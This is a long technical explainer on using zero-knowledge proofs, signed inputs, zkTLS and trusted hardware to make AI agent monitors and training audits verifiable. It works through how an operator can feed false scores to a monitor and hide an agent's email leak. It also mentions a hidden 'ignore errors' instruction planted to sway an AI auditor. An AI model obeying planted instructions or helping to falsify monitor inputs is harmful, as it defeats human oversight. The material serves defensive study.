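| New, not sorted by kind | 14, including at least 2 soundness bugs | None |

zkvmBlast reproduced the soundness bug that Hochrainer reported. Chaliasos and colleagues describe the bug as a way to forge memory reads and give 3.0.5 as the repaired version, but the advisory they link to describes the missing constraint and lists 2.1.0 as the repaired version. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a cautious auditor would ask for version 3.0.5 or later.

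Chaliasos and colleagues call for more attention to completeness bugs because, if Ethereum comes to depend on proofs, one unprovable block could halt the network. For a monitor, the damage is smaller, since the customer only goes without a receipt for a correct verdict. But she can't easily tell whether the zkVM failed or the operator had something to hide.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs instead of searching for them one by one. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 Hypercube in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program called the kernel checks. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examines what they proved. For each of 62 RISC-V instructions, the theorem has roughly this form:

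> If a row of the table satisfies the constraints and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then the state after the instruction is the one the RISC-V specification requires.

For these instructions, such a theorem would expose a missing range check that lets a prover fake a result. But it assumes that the row contains the right register values, and the Lean proofs do not cover the memory checks that are supposed to guarantee this. A bug like RISC Zero's, where the prover substituted one register for another, could therefore remain. The proofs also assume that the separate tables for different instructions fit together, that certain lookup tables are correct, that the tool which copied the constraints into Lean did so accurately, and that SP1's experimental memory-protection option is off. With the option on, the constraints allow instructions to run without a check that they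 belong to the loaded program.

The theorems cover only soundness. In Gunton's comparison, SP1 6.0.2 passed 62 of 64 official RISC-V tests. One failure involved an instruction that SP1 has never implemented. The other involved JALR, a jump instruction that should set the last bit of the target address to 0. SP1 skips this step, so it cannot prove a valid program that relies on it. The Lean theorem for JALR assumes that the address is already a multiple of 4, which excludes the failing case. Compilers hardly ever produce such jumps, so the practical effect is probably small.

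Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verify ordinary Rust code instead of constraints. They translate functions into Lean with automatic tools, then prove that the functions match a mathematical definition. Their eight targets, from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, include finite-field arithmetic, FRI folding and the check that a value belongs to a Merkle tree. The AI system Aleph proved two of the theorems, both about the limit on how far a single round of FRI may fold. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so it would reject a faulty one from Aleph.

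The kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful or the definition is the right one. Earlier research had found that Hax, one of the translation tools, changes the meaning of some Rust code, so Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions. They sometimes had to rewrite a function before the tools could translate it, and the proof then applies to the rewritten version. Their work does not cover Rust's "unsafe" code, the kind that made the write to address 0 possible. Even if FRI were implemented perfectly, RISC Zero's 96 bits of security would still depend on the Toy Problem conjecture.

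### What to record beside a receipt

Security advisories usually list the affected versions, so an auditor who did not record which versions were used cannot tell later whether a receipt is still trustworthy. The verifier's version is more important than the prover's, because the operator can misreport the prover's version and the verifier determines which circuits it accepts.

| Record | Reason |
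|---|---|
| zkVM version the operator claims to have used | Helps match the receipt to advisories |
| zkVM version used to build the guest program | The `sys_read` fault was in the program itself |
| Verifier version and control root (an identifier for the recursion programs it allows) | A faulty verifier accepts forged receipts |
| Form of the receipt | Groth16 adds its own assumptions |
| Security level, and whether it is proven or conjectured | New research can lower it |
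| Date of the check | Shows which faults were public at the time |

The operator should also keep the private input, including the random values used in any commitments. If an advisory later covers the recorded version, the auditor can then ask for a new proof of the same run, with the same commitment in the journal.

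## Why a proof cannot show that its inputs were correctly observed

The operator can get a false "clear" by changing one number in the input before the guest program starts, even if the zkVM has no bugs, the verdict rule is correct, and the customer has the right image ID.

### A valid proof with a false score

The honest scores in the running example are 2, 3 and 4. An operator who changed only the final total, from 9 to 5, failed the test, because the last addition was wrong. This time the operator also changes the third score from 4 to 0:

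| Step | Point | Running total | Score to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 0 |

Now every addition is correct. The totals have the same polynomial as in the failed attempt, T\*(x) = 3 + 6x + 8x², but the scores have a new one:

S\*(x) = 14 + 6x + 4x² + 12x³

The addition rule then gives

T\*(4x) − T\*(x) − S\*(x) = 3 + 12x + 14x² + 5x³ = 5(x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16)

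Dividing by Z leaves no remainder, and the quotient is 5. At the test point z = 2, the left side is 2 − 13 − 2 = −13, which is 4 modulo 17, and the right side is 5 × 11 = 55, which is also 4. The two sides agree at all 17 points, so the customer cannot catch the operator by choosing a different test point. To prove "clear", the operator also writes 7 − total as a number from 0 to 7. Here 7 − 5 = 2 is in that range, so the customer receives a valid receipt for "clear".

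(If the guest program rejects scores below 1, the operator can enter 1 instead. The total is then 6, and the verdict is still "clear".)

The forgeries in the previous section made a verifier accept a false statement, but the statement here is true, because there are three scores (2, 3 and 0) for which the rule returns "clear". Soundness only stops people from proving false statements, so raising the security level from 96 bits to 200 or checking every constraint in Lean would not help.

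A zkVM that could not prove this run would be faulty. If the agent's third action had been harmless and correctly scored 0, an honest operator would also have entered 2, 3 and 0 and would need a receipt. The zkVM receives the same numbers in both cases, so it cannot accept one run and reject the other.

The problem would remain even if the journal revealed all three scores. The customer could then redo the addition herself, but she still would not know what the agent did in its third action.

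### Why every fact reaches the proof as an assertion

The same reasoning applies to any guest program. It has three premises:

1. The guest program receives only bytes from the host. It has no clock, camera or network connection of its own.
2. The prover controls the host. RISC Zero's *Host Code 101* calls the host "an untrusted agent".
3. The proof depends on the outside world only through those bytes. If the host supplies the same bytes on two different days, the receipts are equally valid.

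All of the program's information about the world comes from the prover's assertions. A dishonest prover can therefore supply the same bytes that an honest prover would have supplied if the observations had been more favorable.

The program in RISC Zero's *Hello World* is about the simplest example. The host supplies the number 7, the guest program copies it to the journal, and a valid receipt proves that the host supplied a 7. If the programmer renamed the variable from `input` to `severity`, the receipt would still prove only that the host supplied a 7, not that anyone had correctly observed a severity of 7.

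Even if a zkVM had an instruction that fetches a web page, its proof could not show what the page contained. The processor's equations could determine only what the program does with the page. In the execution trace, the page would be a block of cells that the prover can fill in freely, like the score column. Sigma Prime lists responses from outside services and real-world events among the things a guest program cannot validate.

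Someone other than the prover can supply the input or vouch for it. In Jolt, a zkVM from a16z crypto, an input can be "untrusted advice" or "trusted advice". With untrusted advice, the prover shows only that some input produces the claimed output. With trusted advice, the verifier already holds a commitment made by an outside party, and the prover must show that the input matches it. The verifier still has to trust the outside party, because the proof doesn't show that the party committed to a correct input.

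The argument also does not apply to facts that a program can check by calculation. If the host claims that 91 is not prime and supplies the factors 7 and 13, the guest program can multiply them. No calculation can establish whether an agent sent an email, but signatures are useful here because a program can check whether a certain key signed the sentence "the agent sent an email".

### Fixed, authentic, accurate and complete

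When an operator describes a monitor's input as "verified", the word could refer to any of four properties. Each can fail on its own:

| Property | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The journal identifies the exact data by its hash | The journal contains only "clear", and a year later the operator shows an auditor whatever record fits |
| Authentic | The data came from the claimed source, and nobody altered it on the way | The operator invents a record, and the guest program hashes it |
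| Accurate | The source recorded what happened | The source signs an entry with the wrong recipient |
| Complete | Nothing relevant is missing | Every entry is signed and true, but the email has no entry |

Neither a hash nor a signature can show that the data is accurate or complete. A hash in the journal can show that the data has not changed since it was hashed, and a signature can show that it came from a particular source, if the customer knows that source's public key.

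A record can be inaccurate even if the operator is honest. Suppose the agent's email program reports the recipient's display name, "Finance team", instead of the actual address, and the logging software signs what it receives. The signature is valid and the operator has changed nothing, but the monitor's model scores the action 1 instead of 4 because the record shows an email to the finance team. The total is then 6 and the verdict is "clear".

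Editing a signed input also invalidates its signature. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes this problem for photographs signed by the camera and later cropped. Editing software can sign the cropped version, but viewers then have to trust the software, and an attacker who compromised it could sign any image. A monitor's operator who removes personal details from a signed log would face the same problem.

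An operator may honestly copy an unsigned record that is accurate and complete, but the customer has no evidence that this happened.

### Binding a hash to the input

Even the first property, that the data is fixed, depends on how the programmer writes the guest program. Suppose the operator has sent an auditor c, a commitment to the honest scores 2, 3 and 4. Later the operator enters 2, 3 and 0. The result depends on where the hash in the journal comes from:

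| | The guest program computes the hash | The host passes the hash in |
|---|---|---|
| Private input | r and three scores | c and three scores |
| What the program does | Computes H(r, s₁, s₂, s₃), writes it to the journal and applies the rule | Copies c to the journal and applies the rule |
| Journal for 2, 3 and 0 | "clear" and a hash that differs from the auditor's copy | "clear" and the auditor's c |

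When the host passes in the hash, nothing connects c to the scores. The receipt is valid and the hash matches the auditor's copy, but the match proves only that the operator knows c. Both programs produce journals in the same format, so the auditor has to read the source code to tell which one the operator is using.

The contract in Ethereum's draft standard for policy verdicts must compute the action's hash itself, not accept one from the caller. In one of the draft's test cases, the contract receives a verdict with the wrong hash and must stop before checking the proof. The program and the contract must also hash the same fields in the same order, or honest proofs would fail.

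The contract holds the action itself, whereas a monitor's customer has only a hash and must rely on someone else to tell her that it is the hash of yesterday's record.

A programmer can make a similar mistake with signatures. If the guest program takes the source's public key from the host, the operator can generate a new key pair, sign the scores 2, 3 and 0, and supply the matching public key, and the signature check will pass. Sigma Prime counts public keys among the values that a program should make public so that the verifier can check them. The programmer could also write the key into the program, so that the image ID fixes it.

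As with the 125 possible sets of scores, a hash in the journal can reveal data that is easy to guess. A payment of up to $1 million has 100 million possible amounts in whole cents, and a high-end GPU like the one in RISC Zero's security estimate could try all of them in 4 milliseconds. In a similar example, Sigma Prime adds a random 128-bit "salt". The same GPU would then need more than 10²⁰ years to try every salt for a single amount.

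Long records can also be guessed if an outsider knows most of their contents. The outsider may know the log's format, the time of the action and the standard text of the agent's emails, but not the recipient. If the company directory has 5,000 names, the outsider has only 5,000 possible records to try.

### Hashing earlier, hashing in more places

The operator could publish a hash of the record every evening, before anyone asks for a verdict. If a customer discovers the leak a month later and the operator then removes the email from that day's record, the record will no longer match the published hash.

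An operator could make false entries in the record, publish its hash that evening and prove the verdict the next morning, and every step would be in the right order. Hashing each entry within seconds of the action would leave the operator less time to decide what to falsify. It would not help if the logging software always left out recipients outside the company, because the operator would not have to predict which emails will cause trouble.

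Early hashing also fails if the operator can publish as many hashes as it likes. It could publish one hash for 2, 3 and 4 and another for 2, 3 and 0, then choose between them later. The operator therefore has to label each hash with the agent and period it covers, and customers must accept only one hash for each period.

Another reply is to let many parties hash the record. If the operator sends it to five firms and all five publish the same hash, this proves that they received the same bytes, so the operator cannot easily show one record to a regulator and another to a customer. However, none of the firms watched the agent, and their hashes would match even if the record were false.

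The evidence would be much stronger if the other parties had seen part of the event themselves. In the example, the outside service received part of the customer's file, and the recipient's email provider received the email. If both kept their own records, the operator would need their help to hide what happened. The useful evidence would be what they observed, since hashing would only stop them from changing their records afterwards.

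A third reply is to prove more of the steps, which Balan and colleagues propose for developing AI models, from collecting data to training a model and producing an output. Each proof would show that a step's inputs were the previous step's outputs. They knew of no complete system that does this.

Suppose a monitor's model drew the scores 2, 3 and 4 from a record with hash h, but the operator entered 0. A proof that the model drew those scores from that record would expose the operator, provided the customer knew h. The operator would then have to falsify the record instead. The first step in the chain has no earlier output to compare with, so the verifier can rely on evidence such as signatures on the raw data.

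### What if the customer can ask the source?

The argument so far assumes that the customer sees only what the prover gives her. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that even if she can also question the source of the data, no general method lets her confirm the operator's claim without learning the private data.

One example is an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know whether the conclusion is right, but should not see the records. Checking it requires a physician's judgment of the records. In another example, a company wants to show a partner that a new drug molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure. The partner could test a sample in a laboratory, but could also use the sample to find the structure.

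Computer scientists use the word "oracle" for a function that a program can query but does not calculate itself. The physician and the laboratory test both play this role. The claim to be proven has the form

there exists w such that D^f(x, w) = 1

Here x is the public conclusion, w is the private data and f is the oracle. D is the program that queries f and decides whether w supports x. Without f, the statement would be the kind a zkVM receipt makes, which can be proved in zero knowledge. Chiesa and colleagues note that earlier systems already prove facts about private models and training data, because those audits are ordinary computations.

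The prover and the verifier can both query the oracle. Earlier research showed that, in general, a verifier cannot check such a claim much faster than D runs. Chiesa and colleagues therefore let the verifier take much longer than D and ask whether privacy is then possible.

They prove that it is not, even with a weaker kind of privacy called witness hiding. Witness hiding allows the verifier to learn some of the private data, as long as she cannot recover all of it or find other data that would pass the same check.

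### The table of random bits

The proof uses a computation designed to be hard. An oracle holds a table of random bits with m columns and 2ᵐ rows, and each row has an m-bit label. Given a row's label and a column, the oracle returns the bit in that cell. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros. The label of that row is the private data.

In an illustration with m = 3, the table has eight rows:

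| Row label | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 001 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

With 100 columns, each row has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being all zeros, so nobody could find such a row by searching. Someone who knows the row's label can check it with 100 queries. Chiesa and colleagues compare the rows to molecules and the columns to laboratory tests. A zero means that the molecule passed the test, and one has to name a molecule to request its result.

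Suppose a protocol convinces the verifier without revealing the label. The real table has no all-zero row, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a row at random, say 101, and follows the honest prover's instructions, but treats every bit in that row as zero. The verifier receives the same messages that an honest prover would send if the altered table were real.

The verifier must accept if the altered table is the real one and reject if it is not. The two tables differ only in row 101, so she can tell them apart only by querying that row, which requires its label. A protocol that protects her from this cheating prover must therefore give her the private data.

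The probability that a large random table has no all-zero row is about 37%. Chiesa and colleagues show that three probabilities must add up to at least this much: that the verifier rejects a true claim, that it accepts a false one, and that it can recover a valid label. If each of the first two is 1%, the third is at least about 35%.

The altered score and the altered table both work because the prover sends the same messages in two different situations. In the score example, the customer cannot inspect the agent's third action. In the table example, she can inspect any cell, but she needs the secret to know which one to inspect.

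### Debate and other limits of the result

The theorem also applies to debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and the method assumes that one is honest. If both know the private data, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the prover knows it, the verifier can play both the judge and the honest opponent. The debate then becomes a single-prover protocol, which the theorem rules out. This argument requires the honest opponent to run in polynomial time.

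The theorem shows that no method works for every oracle, but a private check may still be possible for a particular one. Its proof also assumes that the bits in the table are random and independent. Real laboratory tests do not fit this assumption exactly, because similar molecules often give similar results. The theorem therefore does not rule out a private check for a particular drug or medical assessment.

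The paper is dated 2 October 2026, so others have had little time to check it. The researchers wrote the main impossibility proof themselves. They guided AI tools in drafting the proofs for the extension to debate and the construction with signatures, then revised and checked those drafts.

### Signed answers

The impossibility proof relies on the fact that the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the same question herself. Chiesa and colleagues remove this obstacle by having the oracle sign its answers. The signed oracle answers a question q with

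f̂(q) = (a, σ), where σ = Sign(sk, (q, a))

Here a is the answer and sk is the signer's secret key. The signature covers both the question and the answer, so the prover cannot attach the answer to a different question.

The prover could hand all the signed answers to the verifier. This would be convincing, but the questions would reveal the private data. The prover therefore keeps the list and proves in zero knowledge that it has private data w and a list of signed answers that meet two conditions:

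- When D runs on w, it asks exactly these questions, receives these answers and accepts.
- Every signature is valid under the signer's public key.

Checking these conditions is an ordinary computation that never queries the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this method works for every computation that consults an oracle, if collision-resistant hash functions exist. Verification is fast and requires only the signed oracle's public key. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature.

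The proof shows that somebody signed the answers, not that the answers are right, so the verifier has to trust the signer. In the medical example, the verifier trusts the physician to sign only genuine judgments and to keep the signing key safe. For a laboratory test, the laboratory signs, and for a database or an AI model, trusted hardware could sign. The signer also sees the questions, so the physician can see the employee's records even though the employer cannot.

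### Signed scores and signed log entries

Chiesa and colleagues do not discuss monitors that read an agent's record, so the applications that follow are inferences from their theorems.

The closest match is a monitor that relies on a human reviewer. The program sends each action to the reviewer, adds up the scores and compares the total with 8. To confirm the third score, a customer would have to show the reviewer the email, so she would have to see it first. If the reviewer signs each action together with its score, the operator can prove the verdict without revealing either. The operator can no longer replace the 4 with a 0, because the reviewer never signed a 0 for that email. However, the operator could show the reviewer a harmless email that the agent never sent. The signature would be genuine, but it would not show where the email came from.

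A logging service could also act as the oracle. The program might request the third entry in the agent's log for 5 October. This query is harmless and only the answer is private. The impossibility proof does not carry over to this case because it relies on a query that reveals the secret. The customer still could not make the query herself without seeing private data. Signed entries would also help here, because a guest program could check the signature on every entry, apply the monitor's rules, and reveal only the verdict and the public key.

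The question has to include the date, because the theorem treats the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. If the program asked only for "the third entry", the operator could use a signed answer from a quieter day. The program chooses the questions, so the operator cannot skip an entry that the program requests. But the program cannot request an entry for an email that never reached the log.

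The signature is useful only if the operator does not control the key. If the logging service runs on the operator's own servers and the operator can read the key, the operator can easily sign a false entry.

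## Ways of tying a proof's inputs to what happened

The operator got a false "clear" by entering 0 as the score for the email, and the guest program could not detect that the score was false. To prevent this, someone the operator does not control has to vouch for the input in a form the guest program can check. That could be a company that signs messages as they pass through its server, a witness to a web session, the maker of the processor that runs the logging software, or an auditor with a device on a network cable. The customer then has to trust that party as well.

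### Sources that sign each message

Suppose the agent can reach the outside world only through a gateway, a server that another company runs and that forwards the agent's messages. The gateway signs each message before forwarding it:

σ = Sign(sk, (agent, time, message))

Here sk is the gateway's secret key. The signatures protect the record, but the verdict rule works on scores, which come from the monitor's model. If another company runs that model, it can sign the scores together with a hash of the prompt it received. The guest program then does the following:

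1. It checks the gateway's signature on every message, as well as the agent's name and the date.
2. It builds the monitor's prompt from the messages and hashes it.
3. It checks the model provider's signature on that hash and the scores.
4. It applies the verdict rule and writes the verdict to the journal, along with the agent's name, the date and both public keys.

The customer compares the two keys with copies she got elsewhere. The operator can then no longer change the 4 to a 0, as with the signed answers that Chiesa and colleagues propose. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the operator could ask ten times and submit the lowest scores. To prevent this, the provider would have to refuse to sign more than one answer per prompt.

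The customer now trusts the gateway to sign exactly what the agent sent, the model provider to sign only what its model returned, and both to protect their keys.

### ZCAM, a camera app that signs its photos

Succinct, the company behind SP1, has built a working system with signed inputs. As Guibas explains in *Introducing ZCAM*, the company's iPhone app is meant to show that a photo came from a real camera and not from an image generator. It works like this:

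1. The phone creates a private key in its Secure Enclave, a separate processor that never releases the key. Apple signs an attestation, a statement that this key belongs to a particular app on a genuine device.
2. The user takes a photo. The app hashes it, and the Secure Enclave signs the hash.
3. The app adds the signature and the attestation to the photo file as a C2PA manifest, an open format for information about where a file came from.
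4. If the user wants a zero-knowledge proof, the app sends the photo and its manifest to Succinct's prover network. The app then replaces the attestation in the manifest with the proof.

According to Succinct's *ZK Proof Details*, the SP1 program hashes the photo and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It then follows Apple's attestation through a certificate chain to Apple's root certificate, and uses the attested key to check the signature on the photo's hash. Its public outputs are the hash and the root certificate. A verifier hashes the photo herself and checks that the certificate is Apple's.

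Apple's signature is the evidence of where the photo came from, with or without the proof. According to Succinct's *How it Works*, a verifier can also check the signature directly, which is faster and needs no prover network. The proof only hides the attestation data, which would otherwise be visible in the file.

Anyone can write a malicious app that signs whatever image it is given, and Apple may attest to that app's key too. Succinct's *Security* therefore tells verifiers to compare the app's identifier with a list of trusted apps. But the identifier is not one of the two documented public outputs, so unless the SP1 program has the trusted identifier built in, a verifier who sees only the proof could not tell ZCAM from the malicious app.

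The photo's time and place are less well protected than the image. If the user turns on recording for them, the app gets both from GPS and writes them into the manifest. The phone signs the manifest with a second key, but Succinct's *Architecture* shows that Apple attests only to the key that signs the photo's hash. None of the program's documented steps checks the manifest's signature.

Even if everything works, the proof cannot establish what was in front of the camera. Suppose someone generates an image of a dented car for an insurance claim, displays it on a good screen, and photographs the screen with ZCAM. Every check passes because the camera did take the photo. Succinct calls the result "cryptographically valid but visually misleading" and acknowledges in its *FAQs* that the app cannot detect a photo of a photo. The app partly addresses this by recording extra measurements, such as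 a depth map, in which a car on a screen would look flat. Someone still has to interpret these measurements, and they would not help if the claimant photographed a neighbor's dented car.

If the hashes match, the viewer knows that a certain app signed these pixels. Guibas's claim that "the viewer knows the photo is real" is too strong. He acknowledges that attackers have broken secure enclaves before and that they could tamper with software between the camera and the signature. The published code for other developers is unaudited, and he says it is not ready for production.

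A monitor's operator could make an agent appear harmless in much the same way. The operator sets up a second agent under the same name, has it send harmless emails through the gateway, and gives the monitor the resulting log, in which all the signatures are genuine. To prevent this, the gateway must verify which agent is sending each email, and the real agent must have no other way to send email.

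### Proofs about web sessions

Most websites do not sign their responses, so an operator who wants to prove what an email provider's "sent" page contains has no signature to give the guest program. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, does encrypt each message and protect it against changes, using a secret session key that the website and the visitor share.

This assures the visitor that a message came from the website, since nobody else has the key. But here the visitor is the operator, who can use the session key to forge a message that looks exactly like one from the website, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to a customer what the website sent.

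Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain how a third party, here called the notary, can solve this without any change to the website. In a system called DECO, the operator and the notary open the connection together:

1. They carry out the opening exchange jointly, so that each holds only a share of the session key. The website sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The operator logs in and requests the page, with the notary's help.
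3. The operator commits to the encrypted response. It could not have forged this response, because it did not have the whole key.
4. The operator proves a statement about the contents in zero knowledge, for example that the page lists an email to a certain address.

For a monitor, the notary could sign the commitment together with the website's name and the time. The guest program would check the signature, open the commitment and apply the monitor's rules to the page. The journal would show the notary's public key and the website's name.

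The customer was not part of the session, so she has to trust the notary. If the notary reveals its share of the key to the operator too early, the operator can forge any response. She can avoid this problem by acting as the notary herself, but then the session is evidence only to her.

There are two other designs, which prevent forgery in different ways:

| Design | What prevents forgery | Whom the customer trusts besides the website | Examples |
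|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | The operator lacks part of the key until it has committed to the response | The notary | DECO, TLSNotary |
| Proxy | The traffic passes through the notary, which sees the encrypted response | The notary and the network between it and the website | Reclaim, zkPass |
| Trusted hardware | A program in a TEE opens the connection and keeps the key | The hardware maker and whoever houses the machine | Town Crier |

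The proxy design is faster because it avoids the joint opening exchange. However, the operator holds the whole session key, so it can insert a forged response if it can divert the traffic between the notary and the website. Allen and colleagues recommend the shared-key design for high-stakes uses. Companies sell all three kinds as "zkTLS", even though the hardware version uses no zero-knowledge proof.

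None of the designs can show that the website's information is correct. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a program fetches the weather in New York from a weather site, and the customer learns only that the site reported rain. If the operator runs its own mail server, a web-session proof gives very little assurance, because the operator decides what that server returns.

### Trusted execution environments

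A trusted execution environment protects a program from the rest of the machine it runs on, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software. When the program starts, the processor hashes the program's code and configuration. This hash, called the measurement, identifies the program much as an image ID does.

The processor can then sign an attestation report for somebody far away. The report contains the measurement and a nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier has just sent. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gives the checks that the verifier makes:

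- The signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer.
- The measurement matches a program she approves of.
- The nonce is the one she sent, so nobody is replaying an old report.

With a TEE, the operator could run the email gateway on a machine it rents. The gateway program creates its signing key inside the TEE, so the operator can start and stop the program but cannot read the key. The program includes the public key in the attestation report. The guest program checks this report and the signatures on the messages, then writes the measurement, the nonce and the manufacturer's root certificate to the journal.

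A TEE that only reads a record from the operator's disk has the same problem as a guest program, because the operator chooses what is on the disk. The TEE adds evidence about the record only if the events themselves pass through it. The gateway meets this condition, as does running the whole agent inside a TEE, which Jin and colleagues do in *Proof-of-Guardrail*.

Bicakci avoids the problem differently in a design for public agencies that use AI to help score grant proposals. For each proposal, the agency keeps a signed record with a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the scores. The cleaning removes hidden text that might manipulate the model, but it happens outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat it to check that nothing else was removed. The applicant still has the original file,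 so she can check its hash. With an agent's log, there is usually nobody like the applicant who has the original. Bicakci adds that attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision.

TEEs are cheap compared with proofs. Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 7% for running an AI model with 8 billion parameters on NVIDIA's protected GPUs, and almost none for a model with 70 billion. An operator could therefore run the monitor's model and the verdict rule in a TEE and do without the zkVM. The customer would then rely on hardware for the entire verdict, and Allen and colleagues describe several ways in which the hardware can fail:

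- **Physical attacks.** Current server TEEs protect mainly against attacks by software. To keep encryption fast, they turn the same data into the same encrypted data each time. An attack called TEE.Fail exploits this with a device between the processor and its memory.
- **Design mistakes.** In a flaw called ÆPIC Leak, an Intel processor failed to clear old data from an internal register. An attacker could use it to steal secrets from running programs and forge attestations without touching the machine.
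- **The manufacturer.** A hardware maker that cooperated with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and nothing in the protocol would reveal it.

Physical attacks are a particular concern with monitors because the operator, who wants a "clear", has physical access to the processor if the machine is in its own building. The customer should therefore insist on a data center whose owner has no interest in the verdict. An auditor should also record the processor model and firmware version with the receipt, because a flaw discovered later could make old attestations as doubtful as a receipt from a faulty zkVM.

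### Agentic Witnessing: an AI auditor inside a TEE

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a TEE to protect an AI agent that acts as an auditor. An outsider wants to ask questions about a company's private data, such as source code. The auditor reads the files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

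Before the audit, the company hashes every file and sends the auditor a signed list of the hashes. The auditor stops if a file it receives does not match the list. Every request q and response a then extends a hash chain:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

The company and the auditor both sign the chain as it grows, and the outsider gets an answer to each question with a signature that depends on the transcript so far. This commits the company to the files, but the company chose them, just as a monitor's operator chooses the record.

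Rowstron tested the system on 21 published software projects by asking whether each project's code implements its research paper. The answer was yes for 18 projects, partly for two and no for one. On inspection, the unexpected answers seemed right. When he supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, the answer was no for all 21.

Other questions were less reliable. Three of them concerned only the code, such as whether it looked tested, so the wrong paper should not have changed the answers. But 18 of these 63 answers changed (29%). The study reports less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. A second AI tool with full access to the code disagreed with 11 of the original answers. In one case, the auditor had reported insecure homemade cryptography that the second tool could not find. Both used Google's Gemini models, so their agreement elsewhere is not strong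 evidence that the answers are correct.

The processor used in the tests did not support a TEE, so Rowstron emulated the TEE and its attestation. The auditor also sent what it read to Gemini over the internet, so the main reasoning took place outside what a TEE would have protected. A smaller model could run entirely inside a TEE, but he expects it to perform worse.

Rowstron also checked the protocol with two formal tools. He used TLA+ to model a dishonest company that shows the auditor both a clean and a malicious version of the same file. The outsider never accepted an answer unless the hash chain included the data the auditor had read. He used Tamarin, a tool for analyzing cryptographic protocols, to show that an attacker who controls the network cannot obtain the private data, impersonate the auditor or change the transcript unnoticed. Both results assume that the hardware works, and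 neither depends on whether the auditor's answer is right.

A company can still hide an instruction such as "ignore errors" in a file and hope that the auditor's model obeys it. Rowstron accepts this risk because the instruction becomes part of a signed transcript. But the auditor encrypts the full transcript with the company's key, so the outsider cannot read it unless the company decrypts it, perhaps under a court order.

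### Network taps for AI training

All the methods described so far rely on a party that handles the messages or runs the software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes adding a witness that only watches. The proposal is meant to let an AI developer prove how it trained a model, including how much computation it used, without revealing the model. Laws such as the EU AI Act set thresholds for training computation, but regulators have to rely on what developers report.

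The developer first publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the data and the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). During training, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results from each layer at every step. If an auditor later picks a step to check, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and feeds the results to a zkVM as private input. The zkVM checks these results against the published roots and recomputes a random sample of the operations. RISC Zero is the reference zkVM.

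The developer produces all of these commitments itself, so it could fabricate a mutually consistent set for a "phantom" computation while its cluster trained a different model, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out. The altered table with the scores 2, 3 and 0 was similar, since every addition in it was correct.

To prevent it, the auditor attaches a network tap, a passive device that copies and hashes the traffic between the cluster's servers. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer has to show that repeating the step produces the same traffic. If the servers were training something else, the hashes will not match.

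The repeated step must match to the last bit, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ gives 0 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish, so the developer has to force a fixed order, which slows training.

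The developer could replace the auditor's tap with network cards that hash the traffic and attest to their own firmware. These would be easier to install in existing clusters, but the auditor would have to trust the manufacturer, as with a TEE. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see them as a temporary solution.

Most of the figures in the proposal are estimates:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
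| Slowdown from a fixed order of operations | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and 8 GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing with the current code | 1.6–3.3% | Measured |
| Slowdown from hashing with better code | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Total slowdown for a model with 405 billion parameters | 2–10% | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

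The total combines measurements from the small model with the hoped-for hashing code. With the current code, it would be about 3–12%. Eight GPUs fit in one typical server, so the test probably involved none of the traffic between servers that the taps are supposed to record. The total also leaves out a common way of splitting each layer across several GPUs, for which the available repeatable methods reduce communication speed by 64–89%.

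Proving would also be slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one training step requires 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints and assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second. At that rate, proving one step would take about seven hours, so an auditor could check only a small sample of the steps in a long run.

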